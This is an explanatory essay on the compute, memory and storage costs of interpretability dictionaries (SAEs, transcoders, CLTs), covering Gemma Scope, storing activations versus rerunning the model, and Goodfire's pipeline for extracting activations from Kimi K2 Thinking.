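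Google DeepMind ran into this with *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public set of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. Its largest CLTs have a total of 524,288 features across all layers. The table gives the number of decoder weights a CLT of that size would need on each Gemma 3 model. The last column instead keeps the ratio of features per layer to model width the same as on the 1B model.

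| Model | Layers | Width | Decoder blocks | Weights with 524,288 features | Weights with features in proportion to width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 640 | 171 | 3 billion | 1 billion |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 351 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 595 | 23 billion | 68 billion |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 1,176 | 49 billion | 304 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 1,953 | 89 billion | 988 billion |

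With the same total number of features, the CLT for the 27B model is 11 times as large as the one for the 1B model. This understates how much the CLT has to grow, because the 27B model would get only about 8,500 features per layer for a width of 5,376, while the 1B model gets 20,000 for a width of 1,152. Matching the 1B model's ratio of features per layer to width would take nearly a trillion weights for the 27B model.

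McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute needed in several ways. Only 50 to 150 of a CLT's features are active on a typical token, so most of the decoder's multiplications are by zero. They used a sparse kernel, a GPU or TPU routine that skips the zeros, so the amount of arithmetic grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. Ameisen and colleagues had considered such kernels but not built them.

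The weights still have to be held in memory even when their multiplications are skipped. The DeepMind team split the decoder across many processors but barely split the training data, which avoided communication-heavy all-reduces.

They also initialized the CLTs with features from single-layer dictionaries that they had already trained. At first this produced many duplicates, since dictionaries for different layers often contain a feature for the same concept. The team then worked through the layers in order and, each time they picked a feature, ruled out the most similar features in later layers. They used a similar procedure for crosscoders, another kind of multi-layer dictionary. In one crosscoder they checked, the features' directions at the end of training were still fairly similar to their starting directions, so the single-layer training, which takes less compute, had already learned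 much of what the crosscoder needed.

Even with these savings, the release has CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models. The larger models have crosscoders that cover four layers each, along with separate dictionaries for every layer. The resources needed for larger CLTs probably explain the cut-off, but the GPU bill alone can't. Assuming 3 billion training tokens and no sparse kernels, training the trillion-weight CLT for the 27B model would take about 10,000 H100 hours, or $25,000 at the same assumed price, which Google can afford. It would also take the memory of roughly 200 H100s and engineers to get it working, and the team may have had better uses for both.

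For Llama 3.1 405B, the same proportions give 38 trillion decoder weights, about 93 times the model's own weight count. Training them would fill the memory of about 7,500 H100s. Very few organisations have a cluster that large, and those that do mostly use it to train and run models.

### What people can trace with public tools

Later in 2025, Anthropic released open-source tools for circuit tracing, which Ameisen discusses in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast interview. The tools came with a notebook and an interactive display on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, so that people could trace their own prompts without first building the software.

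A tracing tool is only useful for a model that already has a trained dictionary, so public tracing tends to be limited to models for which large companies have released dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* includes a transcoder for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, so researchers can trace models of up to 27 billion parameters. With cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the limit is 1 billion. The type of transcoder affects the results somewhat. When McDougall and colleagues traced the same prompt through the 1B model with both types, the CLT graph needed fewer features to account for a given share of the model's answer.

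People working alone often use much smaller models. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) set out to replace both the MLPs and the attention blocks of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with transcoders. This addresses a gap in Anthropic's graphs, which don't explain attention. A researcher can develop an idea like that on a small model, but testing it on a large one takes far more resources. A reader of Casper's *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024), a critical response to the Sonnet paper, made a similar point two years earlier. The reader wrote that independent researchers could run some of the follow-up tests, but not the scaling experiment.

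Free feature dictionaries let outsiders study the product of an expensive training run. But outsiders can't choose which models the dictionaries cover, and those in *Gemma Scope 2* are all for models far smaller than the largest open-weight models, which have a trillion or more parameters.

### Whether more compute would fix the errors

Some researchers doubt that compute is the main limit on these methods, and point to reconstruction errors instead. With OpenAI's SAE inserted, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this result was typical or even generous, since the equivalent reduction in compute was often closer to a hundredfold. He added that these figures are for one SAE at one layer, and that studying circuits requires inserting several at once, which can make the damage worse.

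The usual reply is that the errors shrink with scale. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues matched the original model more often as they grew. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its circuit work, called the error terms worrying but thought enough compute and further research might eventually make them acceptable. The reader saw few new concepts in the work and credited it mostly to engineering and massive compute.

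OpenAI's measurements allow a rough check. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits a curve to the error of SAEs trained on GPT-4:

**error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)**

Here C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's training compute. An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. The error is about 0.24 at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute and 0.19 at a thousandth. If the curve holds far beyond the range OpenAI tested, training the SAE with as much compute as GPT-4 would reduce the error to 0.15, and no amount of compute would get it below 0.09.

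More compute reduces the error, but very slowly, and according to this fit some error would remain however much compute was used. Letting more features fire on each token can remove some of this remainder, but it also gives researchers more features to read, which is already slow work.

It is also unclear how much the error matters. Replying to Bushnaq, Neel Nanda said that researchers don't know how to evaluate SAE quality, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors. One popular alternative is to have a language model describe each feature and test how well the description predicts when the feature fires. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores fail to separate SAEs trained on trained models from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. A lab could therefore spend a great deal on a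 larger dictionary, get good scores, and still not know whether it understood the model any better.

Even a perfect dictionary might not be enough, because features have to share the residual stream's dimensions, and two features that never fire together can therefore still appear strongly connected. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study these misleading connections in a single-layer transformer. They wanted the smallest realistic model in which they could identify such connections and measure their effects, although Anthropic could have given them a much larger one.

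In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire questioned whether anyone needs the dictionaries. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its early evidence of tangled neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons directly in models with up to trillions of weights. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. For example, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when the Goodfire team removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, its loss (a measure of prediction error) rose by only 2.9%.

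If this holds up, it removes most of the costs above. Llama 3.1 405B already has 6.7 million MLP neurons, which researchers can use without training or storing a second network. They would still have to run the model over a lot of text and pay for AI agents to write the descriptions. Ameisen and colleagues had expected that graphs made from raw neurons would produce plenty of interesting insights. But Goodfire's results are only weeks old, the company sells interpretability tools, and, as testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the big labs can tell whether the results apply to closed models.

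Demand for very large dictionaries may be falling anyway. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar move by Anthropic's team.

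## Gemma Scope and the storage of activations

Google DeepMind has twice trained and released feature dictionaries for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Both times, the team first saved tens of petabytes of the models' activations to disk so that it could train many dictionaries on the same data. The team argued that storing activations is much cheaper than rerunning the model. Outside groups face the same choice with far less disk space, so the argument may not hold for them.

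### Two releases

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presented SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for three layers of the 27B model. Each layer of the two smaller models has SAEs at three sites: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 SAEs. The team trained most of them at several levels of sparsity (how many features fire on a typical token), for a total of over 2,000.

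In December 2025, McDougall and colleagues released a second set, which covers all five sizes of Gemma 3.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | Three layers of 9B | All five models |
| Dictionaries on every layer | SAEs, plus transcoders for 2B | SAEs and transcoders |
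| Features in the widest SAEs | 1 million | 1 million |
| Weights in all dictionaries | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Activations saved | About 20 PiB (22.5 PB) | About 110 PB |

A pebibyte (PiB) is 2⁵⁰ bytes, about 13% more than a petabyte. A tebibyte (TiB) is 10% larger than a terabyte, and a gibibyte (GiB) is 7% larger than a gigabyte.

The saved data grew about fivefold, mostly because of the change in models. The five Gemma 3 models produce 3.1 times as many numbers per token as Gemma 2 2B and 9B together, based on multiplying each model's width by its number of layers and adding the results. The rest of the growth probably comes from the MLP inputs that transcoders need and from chat conversations.

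The software changed much less. McDougall and colleagues adapted the 2024 training code, keeping its shuffling method and its way of splitting single-layer dictionaries across processors. They reused much of the work behind the first release, which Lieberum and colleagues had called a significant engineering challenge.

### How much compute the first release took

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, for the first release. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), the project used about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B.

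*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives GPT-3's total training compute. For Gemma 2 9B, *Gemma 2* (2024) gives 9.24 billion weights and 8 trillion training tokens. Multiplying these together and then by six gives an estimate of the total, because training takes about six operations per weight per token.

| | Operations to train it | Share | Operations for Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
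| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 20% | 6.3 × 10²² |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 × 10²³ | 15% | 6.7 × 10²² |

The two statements agree to within about 6%. However, the 15% in the second excludes the compute used by the larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B was trained to imitate. If that model was Gemma 2 27B, as *Gemma 2* implies, generating its predictions took another 4.4 × 10²³ operations, and Gemma Scope's share of the total would be about 7%.

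Nearly all of Gemma Scope's compute went into training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Training an SAE with 131,072 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations over 8 billion tokens. The team trained SAEs of this size at 126 sites, with about five sparsity levels per site, and these account for nearly half the total compute. Running Gemma 2 9B once over the same 8 billion tokens takes 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.2% of the total.

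So one pass through Gemma used almost none of the project's compute, but it takes three times as much compute as training one of those SAEs. The team trained well over a thousand SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. Rerunning the model for each of them, even if each run stopped at the layer it needed, would have taken more compute than training all the SAEs. The team had to share passes between SAEs, so it saved the activations to disk.

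### From the model to disk and back

Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma over ordinary pretraining text and recorded the activations. They shuffled the vectors in buckets of about a million and saved them, at four bytes per number, in files, or shards, of 10 to 20 GiB. A million vectors from the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B take up 13.4 GiB, so each shard is probably one bucket.

A bucket of that size fits in one computer's memory, so the team avoided the multi-pass shuffle that Anthropic had to build. If documents average 1,000 tokens, each bucket mixes about a thousand documents, far more than the four in an unshuffled batch. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that a perfect shuffle would not improve results much, but did not check this systematically.

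They put the storage for 8 billion tokens at one site of Gemma 2 9B at about 100 TiB. The sum is simple:

**8 billion tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes = 115 TB = 104 TiB**

This is more than three times the 33 TB that Goodfire later stored from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. The same calculation for all three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models gives about 18 PiB, close to the team's figure of 17 PiB. Longer training runs for the widest SAEs, the three layers of the 27B model and spare tokens bring the total to about 20 PiB.

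Reading the data back was harder than its size alone suggests. A language model in training reads only a few bytes per token, because its input is each token's number in the vocabulary. An SAE on Gemma 2 9B reads 14,336 bytes per token and does comparatively little arithmetic with them. The team's code processed a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds when training an SAE with 131,072 features on eight TPU v3 chips (Google's own AI processors). Each batch is 59 MB, so the disks have to deliver 1.3 GB per second, which is consistent with the team's statement that one SAE needs more than 1 GiB per second. At 1.3 GB per second, 8 billion tokens take about a day.

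A hard drive typically reads about 0.25 GB per second, so a single training job needs at least five drives reading at once. Smaller SAEs need even faster disks because they do less arithmetic per vector. An SAE with 16,384 features does an eighth as much, so the same chips could in principle process 10 GB per second. For SAEs that small, the team found that copying vectors onto the chips took longer than training on them.

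Five jobs that train the same SAE at five sparsity levels would normally each read the same 115 TB from disk. Lieberum and colleagues therefore put shared servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server reads its own slice of the data for one site and keeps a buffer of batches in memory. Any job working on that site can request batches from the buffer, and the server keeps replacing the oldest ones with new data. For training SAEs on all 126 sites of Gemma 2 9B at once, at five sparsity levels, sharing would reduce the required disk reads from roughly 820 GB per second to 165 GB per second.

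Jobs run at different speeds and sometimes crash, so each one keeps track of the batches it has used. If a job falls behind, the servers loop through the data again to supply what it missed. Two SAEs may therefore see different data in a different order. This makes comparisons between them slightly less controlled, but the team thought the tradeoff was well worth it.

### Testing the claim that storage is cheaper

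Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically "at least an order of magnitude cheaper" than regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, though they noted that the exact numbers depend on the model and infrastructure. They did not publish the calculation, but we can redo it with current prices.

Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 93 hours on one H100 at 40% of its rated speed. H100s rented for $2.95 per hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the pass costs about $280. The estimate depends on which rental price is used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $3.53 in mid-October, well above what customers actually paid.

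Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives a price of $1,216 for a 30 TB hard drive in August 2026, or about $40 per terabyte. It also gives $12.86 million for a complete 25 PB system that combines hard drives with faster flash storage, or about $514 per terabyte. Both prices come from a vendor of such systems. The table spreads them over five years and excludes power and staff costs. For cloud storage, it assumes a list price of $20 per terabyte per month and no charge for reading the data.

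| | One site (115 TB) | All 126 sites (15.1 PB) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model again | $280 | $280 |
| Bare hard drives, 10 days | $25 | $3,400 |
| Bare hard drives, 100 days | $255 | $34,000 |
| Complete system, 10 days | $320 | $43,000 |
| Complete system, 100 days | $3,200 | $430,000 |
| Cloud storage, 10 days | $760 | $101,000 |
| Cloud storage, 100 days | $7,600 | $1 million |

The top row is the same in both columns because one forward pass produces activations for every layer. The claim holds only if storage costs $28 or less, which is true only for a single site kept on bare hard drives for ten days. With cloud storage, the claim fails for every entry in the table. Keeping one site for ten days costs nearly three times as much as running the model again, and keeping all sites for 100 days costs over 3,000 times as much.

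The $280 is a low estimate. At full speed, one H100 running Gemma 2 9B would produce about 45 GB of activations per second across all the sites. Few systems could move data that fast, so the GPU would be idle much of the time. But even if this made the pass ten times as expensive, storing one site's activations in the cloud would be only about four times cheaper than the pass over ten days, and more expensive over 100 days.

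Google, by contrast, owns its disks and presumably pays close to the bare drive price, which was also much lower then. The same 30 TB drive cost $495 in the third quarter of 2025. At that price, a pass costs 27 times as much as storing one site for ten days, and almost three times as much as storing it for 100 days. The claim probably also depends on each rerun serving only one site, because with bare drives at today's price, ten days of storage is no longer cheaper once a pass serves more than 11 sites.

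Storage compares better with rerunning the model as models get larger, because the cost of a forward pass grows with the number of weights, while the storage for one site grows only with the width. From Gemma 2 9B to Llama 3.1 405B, the weights increase nearly fiftyfold and the width less than fivefold. A pass over 8 billion tokens with the Llama model would cost about $13,400. Its residual stream at one layer would fill 524 TB. Keeping that on bare drives would cost about $120 for ten days and $1,200 for 100 days, so the claim holds over the whole range for someone who owns the disks and wants a single layer. In the cloud, ten days would cost $3,500, about a quarter of the price of a rerun, and 100 days would cost $35,000. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from storage because each token passes through only a few experts.

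Storing each number in two bytes instead of four would halve the storage required. Lieberum and colleagues used four bytes in all their experiments, but found that running the finished SAEs and Gemma at two bytes made a negligible difference. They did not report whether training on two-byte activations works equally well.

The better reason for storing activations may be researchers' time. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to vary sparsity separately from other settings and retrain SAEs whenever they liked. A team that doesn't yet know which settings work may train on the same site twenty times in a month, with each attempt depending on the last. Twenty full passes through Gemma 2 9B, one for each attempt, would cost about $5,500, compared with $2,300 for a month of cloud storage. Storage is cheaper above about eight reruns a month per site.

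### Generating activations on the fly

Lieberum and colleagues concede that training on activations as the model produces them, without saving them, is better when disk space has a hard limit, the disks are too slow, or the team already knows exactly which settings it wants.

Sparsify, a public library from the research group EleutherAI, works this way. According to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, it computes activations on the fly instead of saving them to disk, so it can handle very large models and datasets. However, trying other settings on the same model takes longer because the library has to recompute the activations each time.

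Generating activations on the fly is most efficient when many dictionaries train on the same pass, but they all have to be in GPU memory at once. One SAE with 131,072 features on Gemma 2 9B takes about 15 GB, including gradients and running averages, so five sparsity levels for a single site nearly fill an H100. Training all 126 sites together at five levels would take roughly 120 H100s for the dictionaries alone. A group with fewer GPUs could train a few sites at a time, at $280 or less for each extra pass. It would avoid storing 15 PB, but would use a modest amount of extra GPU time and lose some flexibility.

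On small models the choice hardly matters. In *training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*, a LessWrong post, the researcher saved 300 million activations from the smallest GPT-2 on Amazon's cloud storage and trained an SAE with 24,576 features on them in 26 minutes, not counting the time to generate the activations. At four bytes per number, they take up less than a terabyte and would cost under $20 a month to store at the price assumed above.

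### What outsiders do with the dictionaries

Someone who only wants to use a finished dictionary needs none of this equipment. The public library SAELens downloads one in a few lines:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

suite = "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post"
name = "layer_17_width_64k_l0_medium"
dictionary, settings, firing_rates = SAE.from_pretrained(suite, name)
```

This SAE has about 65,000 features and reads the residual stream halfway through the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. McDougall and colleagues recommend this size and sparsity for most purposes. At four bytes per weight, the SAE takes up 1.3 GB. If the team again used 8 billion tokens, the activations it was trained on took up about 82 TB.

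Google DeepMind's releases contain the dictionaries but not the activations, so a researcher with a new way of training dictionaries still has to run the model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, used activations freshly extracted from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and trained some of its SAEs on only 50 million tokens. For comparison, it included SAEs from the first Gemma Scope, which had trained on at least 80 times as many. Two years after their release, these SAEs still served as a standard that a small project could not have produced on the same budget.

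Other researchers study the models or the dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues credit the first release with enabling work on hallucination, secret knowledge in models, and training safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) builds on the second release to study how further training changes a model. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatic descriptions of features still fit when the text changes language, script or wording. It covers all 136 layers of Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B combined, each with its own SAE.

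Even without the release, the cost of GPU time would not have ruled out that last study. By the same arithmetic as before, training SAEs with 16,384 features for all 136 layers, at 4 billion tokens each, would cost about $1,500 in H100 time if everything worked the first time and each model ran only once. The researchers would also have needed code to train dozens of SAEs at once, and would probably have failed several times before finding good settings. A study of their own SAEs would also have answered a different question, because they wanted to check the tools that other people use. They write that they "deliberately use standard, publicly released models, SAEs, and labels".

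Reproducing the whole first release would cost about $135,000 in compute at current H100 prices. Storing the 22.5 PB of activations in the cloud would cost another $450,000 a month, so an outside group would almost certainly generate activations on the fly and would have to plan its experiments around that.

Free dictionaries also influence which models people study. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research, and there is weak evidence that this has worked. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of how stable SAE features are, reports steering results for eight models, five of which are the Gemma 3 sizes that the second release covers. But Gemma is also popular for other reasons, and nobody seems to have counted how many papers switched models after a release. Still, a researcher who needs SAEs for every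 layer of several sizes of the same model has few alternatives.

Alibaba's Qwen team now competes for the same researchers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs for seven Qwen models, which the team offers as a foundation for community research on the Qwen family. The SAEs cover the residual stream at every layer but not the attention or MLP outputs. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, a design that many of the largest open-weight models use but Gemma Scope does not cover. The team also intends the SAEs for practical use. In one example, a model answered an English prompt with Chinese mixed in, and suppressing a single Chinese-language feature fixed the problem. A company that releases its SAEs for free may get outside help finding and correcting such faults in its models.

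The largest model in any of the three releases has 35 billion weights. Free dictionaries exist for some other families too, including the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* used to check its Gemma results. But a researcher who wants dictionaries for every layer of a model with hundreds of billions of weights will probably have to train them, which requires extracting the model's activations first.

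## Goodfire's extraction of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking is a trillion-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025 for anyone to download. In February 2026, Michael Anderson, Michael Byun and Tucker Fross of Goodfire described how they had recorded its activations on 3 billion tokens of text in one night. Because the weights were public, none of the obstacles they faced came from secrecy.

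Goodfire had more resources than a typical outsider, though. It announced $150 million in new funding that month and had more than 40 staff, according to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with employees Mark Bissell and Myra Deng.

NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) lists 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 384 experts for Kimi, which uses only 32 billion of its weights for any one token. Moonshot trained it to run with four-bit weights, which take up at least 500 GB. They fit on one node, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, a copy of Moonshot's instructions, gives eight H200 GPUs as the smallest standard set-up. At two bytes per weight, Kimi would have needed 2 TB and several nodes.

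### What a fast engine does to a hook

Goodfire assumes a naive approach would process 100 tokens per second. At that speed, three billion tokens would take 347 days, which the company rounds up to "over a year". The team therefore modified the source code of SGLang, which it expected to need fewer changes than vLLM. These inference engines are fast partly because they rearrange computation, and four of their techniques interfere with using hooks to extract activations.

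SGLang joins the tokens of all the requests in a batch end to end. For example, a hook receives documents of 500, 2,000 and 700 tokens as one block of 3,200 rows, with nothing in the block to mark where each document begins. The attention calculation keeps the documents separate because the engine also passes it their lengths.

Moonshot's instructions for vLLM cap each pass at 32,768 tokens to limit peak memory use, so vLLM must split a 100,000-token document across at least four passes. The hook receives the document's vectors separately from each pass, possibly alongside vectors from other documents.

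Tensor parallelism splits Kimi's weights over eight GPUs, so a hook can collect partial sums or eight copies of the same vectors.

A program on the CPU normally sends operations to the GPU one at a time. When the operations are short, as in decode, the GPU can spend much of its time waiting for the next one. A CUDA graph is a recording of the whole sequence, which the GPU can replay with very little help from the CPU. But ordinary Python does not run during a replay, as LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) explains. A PyTorch hook is ordinary Python, so it would run while the engine made the recording but not during replays. The recording could include an instruction to copy an activation to a fixed address, but not a decision made in Python, such as copying the activation only for certain requests.

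### Two simplifications

Goodfire avoided two of these problems. First, it read the residual stream just after a layer had added its MLP output. By then the all-reduce has given each GPU a full copy of the vector, so no code has to assemble it from pieces. Presumably only one of the eight GPUs saved its copy, since saving all eight would have turned 43 TB of data into 344 TB.

Second, it ran only prefill. If the earlier tokens are the same, a transformer computes the same activations for a token whether it reads that token or has just written it, apart from small rounding differences. Researchers can therefore study Kimi's own reasoning by letting it write its answers at full speed with no hooks attached, then feeding the answers back as prompts.

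Generating the answers still takes time. vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Usage Guide* reports a peak of about 2,600 output tokens per second in a test of ordinary serving on eight H200s. At that rate per node, ten nodes would need 32 hours to generate 3 billion tokens, about five times as long as Goodfire took to process that many. Goodfire does not say how much of its text came from Kimi.

Because the team ran only prefill, it could also switch off CUDA graphs without losing much speed. A graph of the whole model suits decode but not prefill, where the number of tokens changes from one pass to the next, according to SGLang's *Piecewise CUDA Graph*. By August 2026, SGLang was using graphs for prefill by default, so anyone repeating the work now might lose more speed by switching them off. LMSYS found that prefill ran 1.7 times as fast with graphs on gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion weights,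 when it sent one request at a time. Large batches would probably gain less, because their operations take longer and the GPU waits less between them. The new design also still runs Python in the breaks between recorded segments, which look like good places for hooks.

### From the GPU to disk

The remaining problem was to get the data out without stalling the model. If a pass contains 32,768 tokens, the hook receives a block of 32,768 × 7,168 numbers, or 470 MB at two bytes per number. At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens per second, the next block arrives 2.3 seconds later.

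The hook first copies the block to a staging buffer in the same GPU's memory, which takes roughly 0.3 milliseconds on an H100. Goodfire reserved the memory for these buffers in advance, so the hook does not have to wait for memory to be allocated. The hook then adds a short record to a queue in CPU memory. The record contains the buffer's location, the information needed to identify the tokens, and a CUDA event, a marker that shows when the GPU has finished the copy. After that, the model can continue running.

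A separate CPU thread takes the record from the queue, waits for the event, and copies the block to pinned CPU memory. The operating system can move ordinary memory, so data from the GPU normally goes through an intermediate buffer and gets copied twice. Pinned memory stays in place, so the GPU's copying hardware can write to it directly. *Accelerating data transfer with CUDA devices using pinned memory* reports speeds of 26.8 GB per second with pinned memory and 10.5 without it on a consumer graphics card. At the higher speed, the block takes 18 milliseconds to copy. Copying while the GPU computes also requires pinned memory, along with a separate stream (a queue of GPU operations), according to NVIDIA's *How to Overlap Data Transfers in CUDA C/C++*.

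The events matter because the Python command that starts a copy returns before the data has finished moving. If a program reuses the buffer before then, the data is silently corrupted, according to PyTorch's *Pinned memory* (2026). A researcher could train an SAE on the corrupted data without noticing.

Finally, another CPU thread compresses the block and writes it to disk. A single hard drive writing 0.25 GB per second would need about 1.4 seconds, still less than 2.3 seconds. The disk is the slowest part of the chain, so this thread also collects data into larger batches to smooth out differences in speed. If the disk stayed slower than the model, every buffer would eventually fill, and the post does not explain what happens then.

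### Matching vectors to tokens

The writing thread also has to undo SGLang's rearrangements. Here is a small example, with passes of eight tokens and two documents, A with 5 tokens and B with 12:

| Pass | Rows in the block | Document | Positions in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–4 | A | 0–4 |
| 1 | 5–7 | B | 0–2 |
| 2 | 0–7 | B | 3–10 |
| 3 | 0 | B | 11 |

For each pass, the thread needs an ordered list of the documents, the number of tokens each contributed, and the number of tokens from each that the engine had already processed. It cuts the block at the boundaries between documents, then finds each row's position in its document by adding the number of earlier tokens to the row's index in its piece. For example, the sixth row of the second pass has index 5, so it belongs to position 3 + 5 = 8 of document B. The thread saves each piece with its document and position so that later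 programs can join the pieces without any information about SGLang.

This is simple arithmetic, but the inputs are easy to misread because some of SGLang's internal fields, including the one for sequence lengths, mean different things in prefill and decode. SGLang's developers have had trouble with it too. A user reported that SGLang's built-in option for returning these vectors worked for one request at a time, but in a batch it assigned the vectors for several requests to one or a few of them.

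Caching can also cause errors. If two prompts begin with the same text, an engine can reuse the stored attention results and skip those tokens, so a hook can't record their activations. One user who tried a proposed fix, SGLang's *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025), found that sending the same prompt several times still returned a vector for only one token. Someone extracting activations would have to turn this cache off or accept gaps wherever documents share an opening.

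An SAE could train well on vectors labelled with the wrong tokens, since training doesn't use the tokens' identities. The mislabelling would cause problems later, when people or language models tried to name each feature from the texts that activate it most. If every vector were off by one token, the examples would highlight the wrong words.

### Checking the speed and the storage

Goodfire's ten nodes each processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 3 billion tokens take 5.95 hours, which matches the six hours it reports. A more naive approach on the same nodes would have taken "closer to a week", which works out to about 500 tokens per second per node. The finished pipeline was therefore nearly 30 times as fast.

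Storing 3 billion vectors of 7,168 numbers at two bytes each would take 43 TB. Goodfire reports about 33 TB after compression, which works out to 12.3 bits per number instead of 16. The company does not name its method, but lossless compression could plausibly save this much, because activations mostly fall within a limited range, so part of each number is repetitive.

The slowdown from extraction is harder to estimate, because Goodfire gives no speed for the same set-up without it. In vLLM's serving test, a node processed 10,463 tokens per second, or 13,290 with an extra form of parallelism. About 95% of those tokens were input, so the test was fairly close to Goodfire's job, but the engine also had to write answers, which is slow. Goodfire's 14,000 tokens per second is at least in the normal range for this model. It corresponds to only about 11% of the rated arithmetic speed of eight H100s,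 so a better-tuned engine could perhaps go faster.

The extraction used 80 GPUs for six hours, or 480 GPU hours. At the rate of $2.95 per H100 hour used for Gemma Scope, that would cost about $1,400, which many university groups could pay. But they would have lacked the modified engine in early 2026, and Goodfire doesn't report how many weeks its engineers spent on it.

### Why one layer

Goodfire saved activations from one layer for what it calls an initial pass, and doesn't explain the choice further. Repeating the same calculation for every layer makes the reason fairly clear.

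| | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Data per token | 14 KB | 874 KB |
| Data per second from each node | 0.2 GB | 12.2 GB |
| Copying a 32,768-token block to pinned memory | 18 ms | 1.1 s |
| Writing the block to one hard drive | 1.4 s | 88 s |
| Total before compression | 43 TB | 2.6 PB |
| Total after compression at the same ratio | 33 TB | 2.0 PB |
| Cloud storage at $20 per TB | $660 a month | $40,000 a month |

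With 2.3 seconds between blocks, the link from GPU to CPU could keep up with all 61 layers, but each node would need about 38 hard drives writing at once, or several fast flash drives, to store the data. The CPU would also have to compress 12 GB every second. A group interested in a few layers could save perhaps five of them with ordinary equipment and rerun the model for others at $1,400 per run.

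Bissell told Latent Space that a person could in principle go through "all 43,000 concepts" in the dictionary, so it probably had a little over 43,000 features. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. Even with 65,536 features, one training run over all 3 billion vectors would take about 12 H100 hours, compared with 480 GPU hours to extract them. Each SAE reads only one layer, so Google DeepMind could use the activations from each pass through Gemma to train hundreds of SAEs, but Goodfire describes training only one.

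### A slang feature and a live demonstration

Bissell demonstrated the result on the podcast. He asked Kimi, running on a single node in Goodfire's office, to look for a bug in the SGLang code. While it worked, he amplified feature 43205, which the team had linked to Gen Z slang. After a short delay, Kimi began using slang in its reasoning and answers. It could still call tools, which suggests the change did not badly disrupt the rest of the model. Bissell also mentioned features for brevity and choice of programming language.

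He seems to have applied the feature at layers 20, 30 and 40. Goodfire's post describes activations from a single layer, so the team either added one layer's direction at all three layers or had trained more than one SAE.

The steering code used the same modified engine, and Goodfire says the work on reading activations made it easier to change them. But steering a live answer has to happen during decode, a phase the extraction run had avoided. The post doesn't include how the team did this. Bissell called the demonstration "pretty hacky" and fragile behind the scenes.

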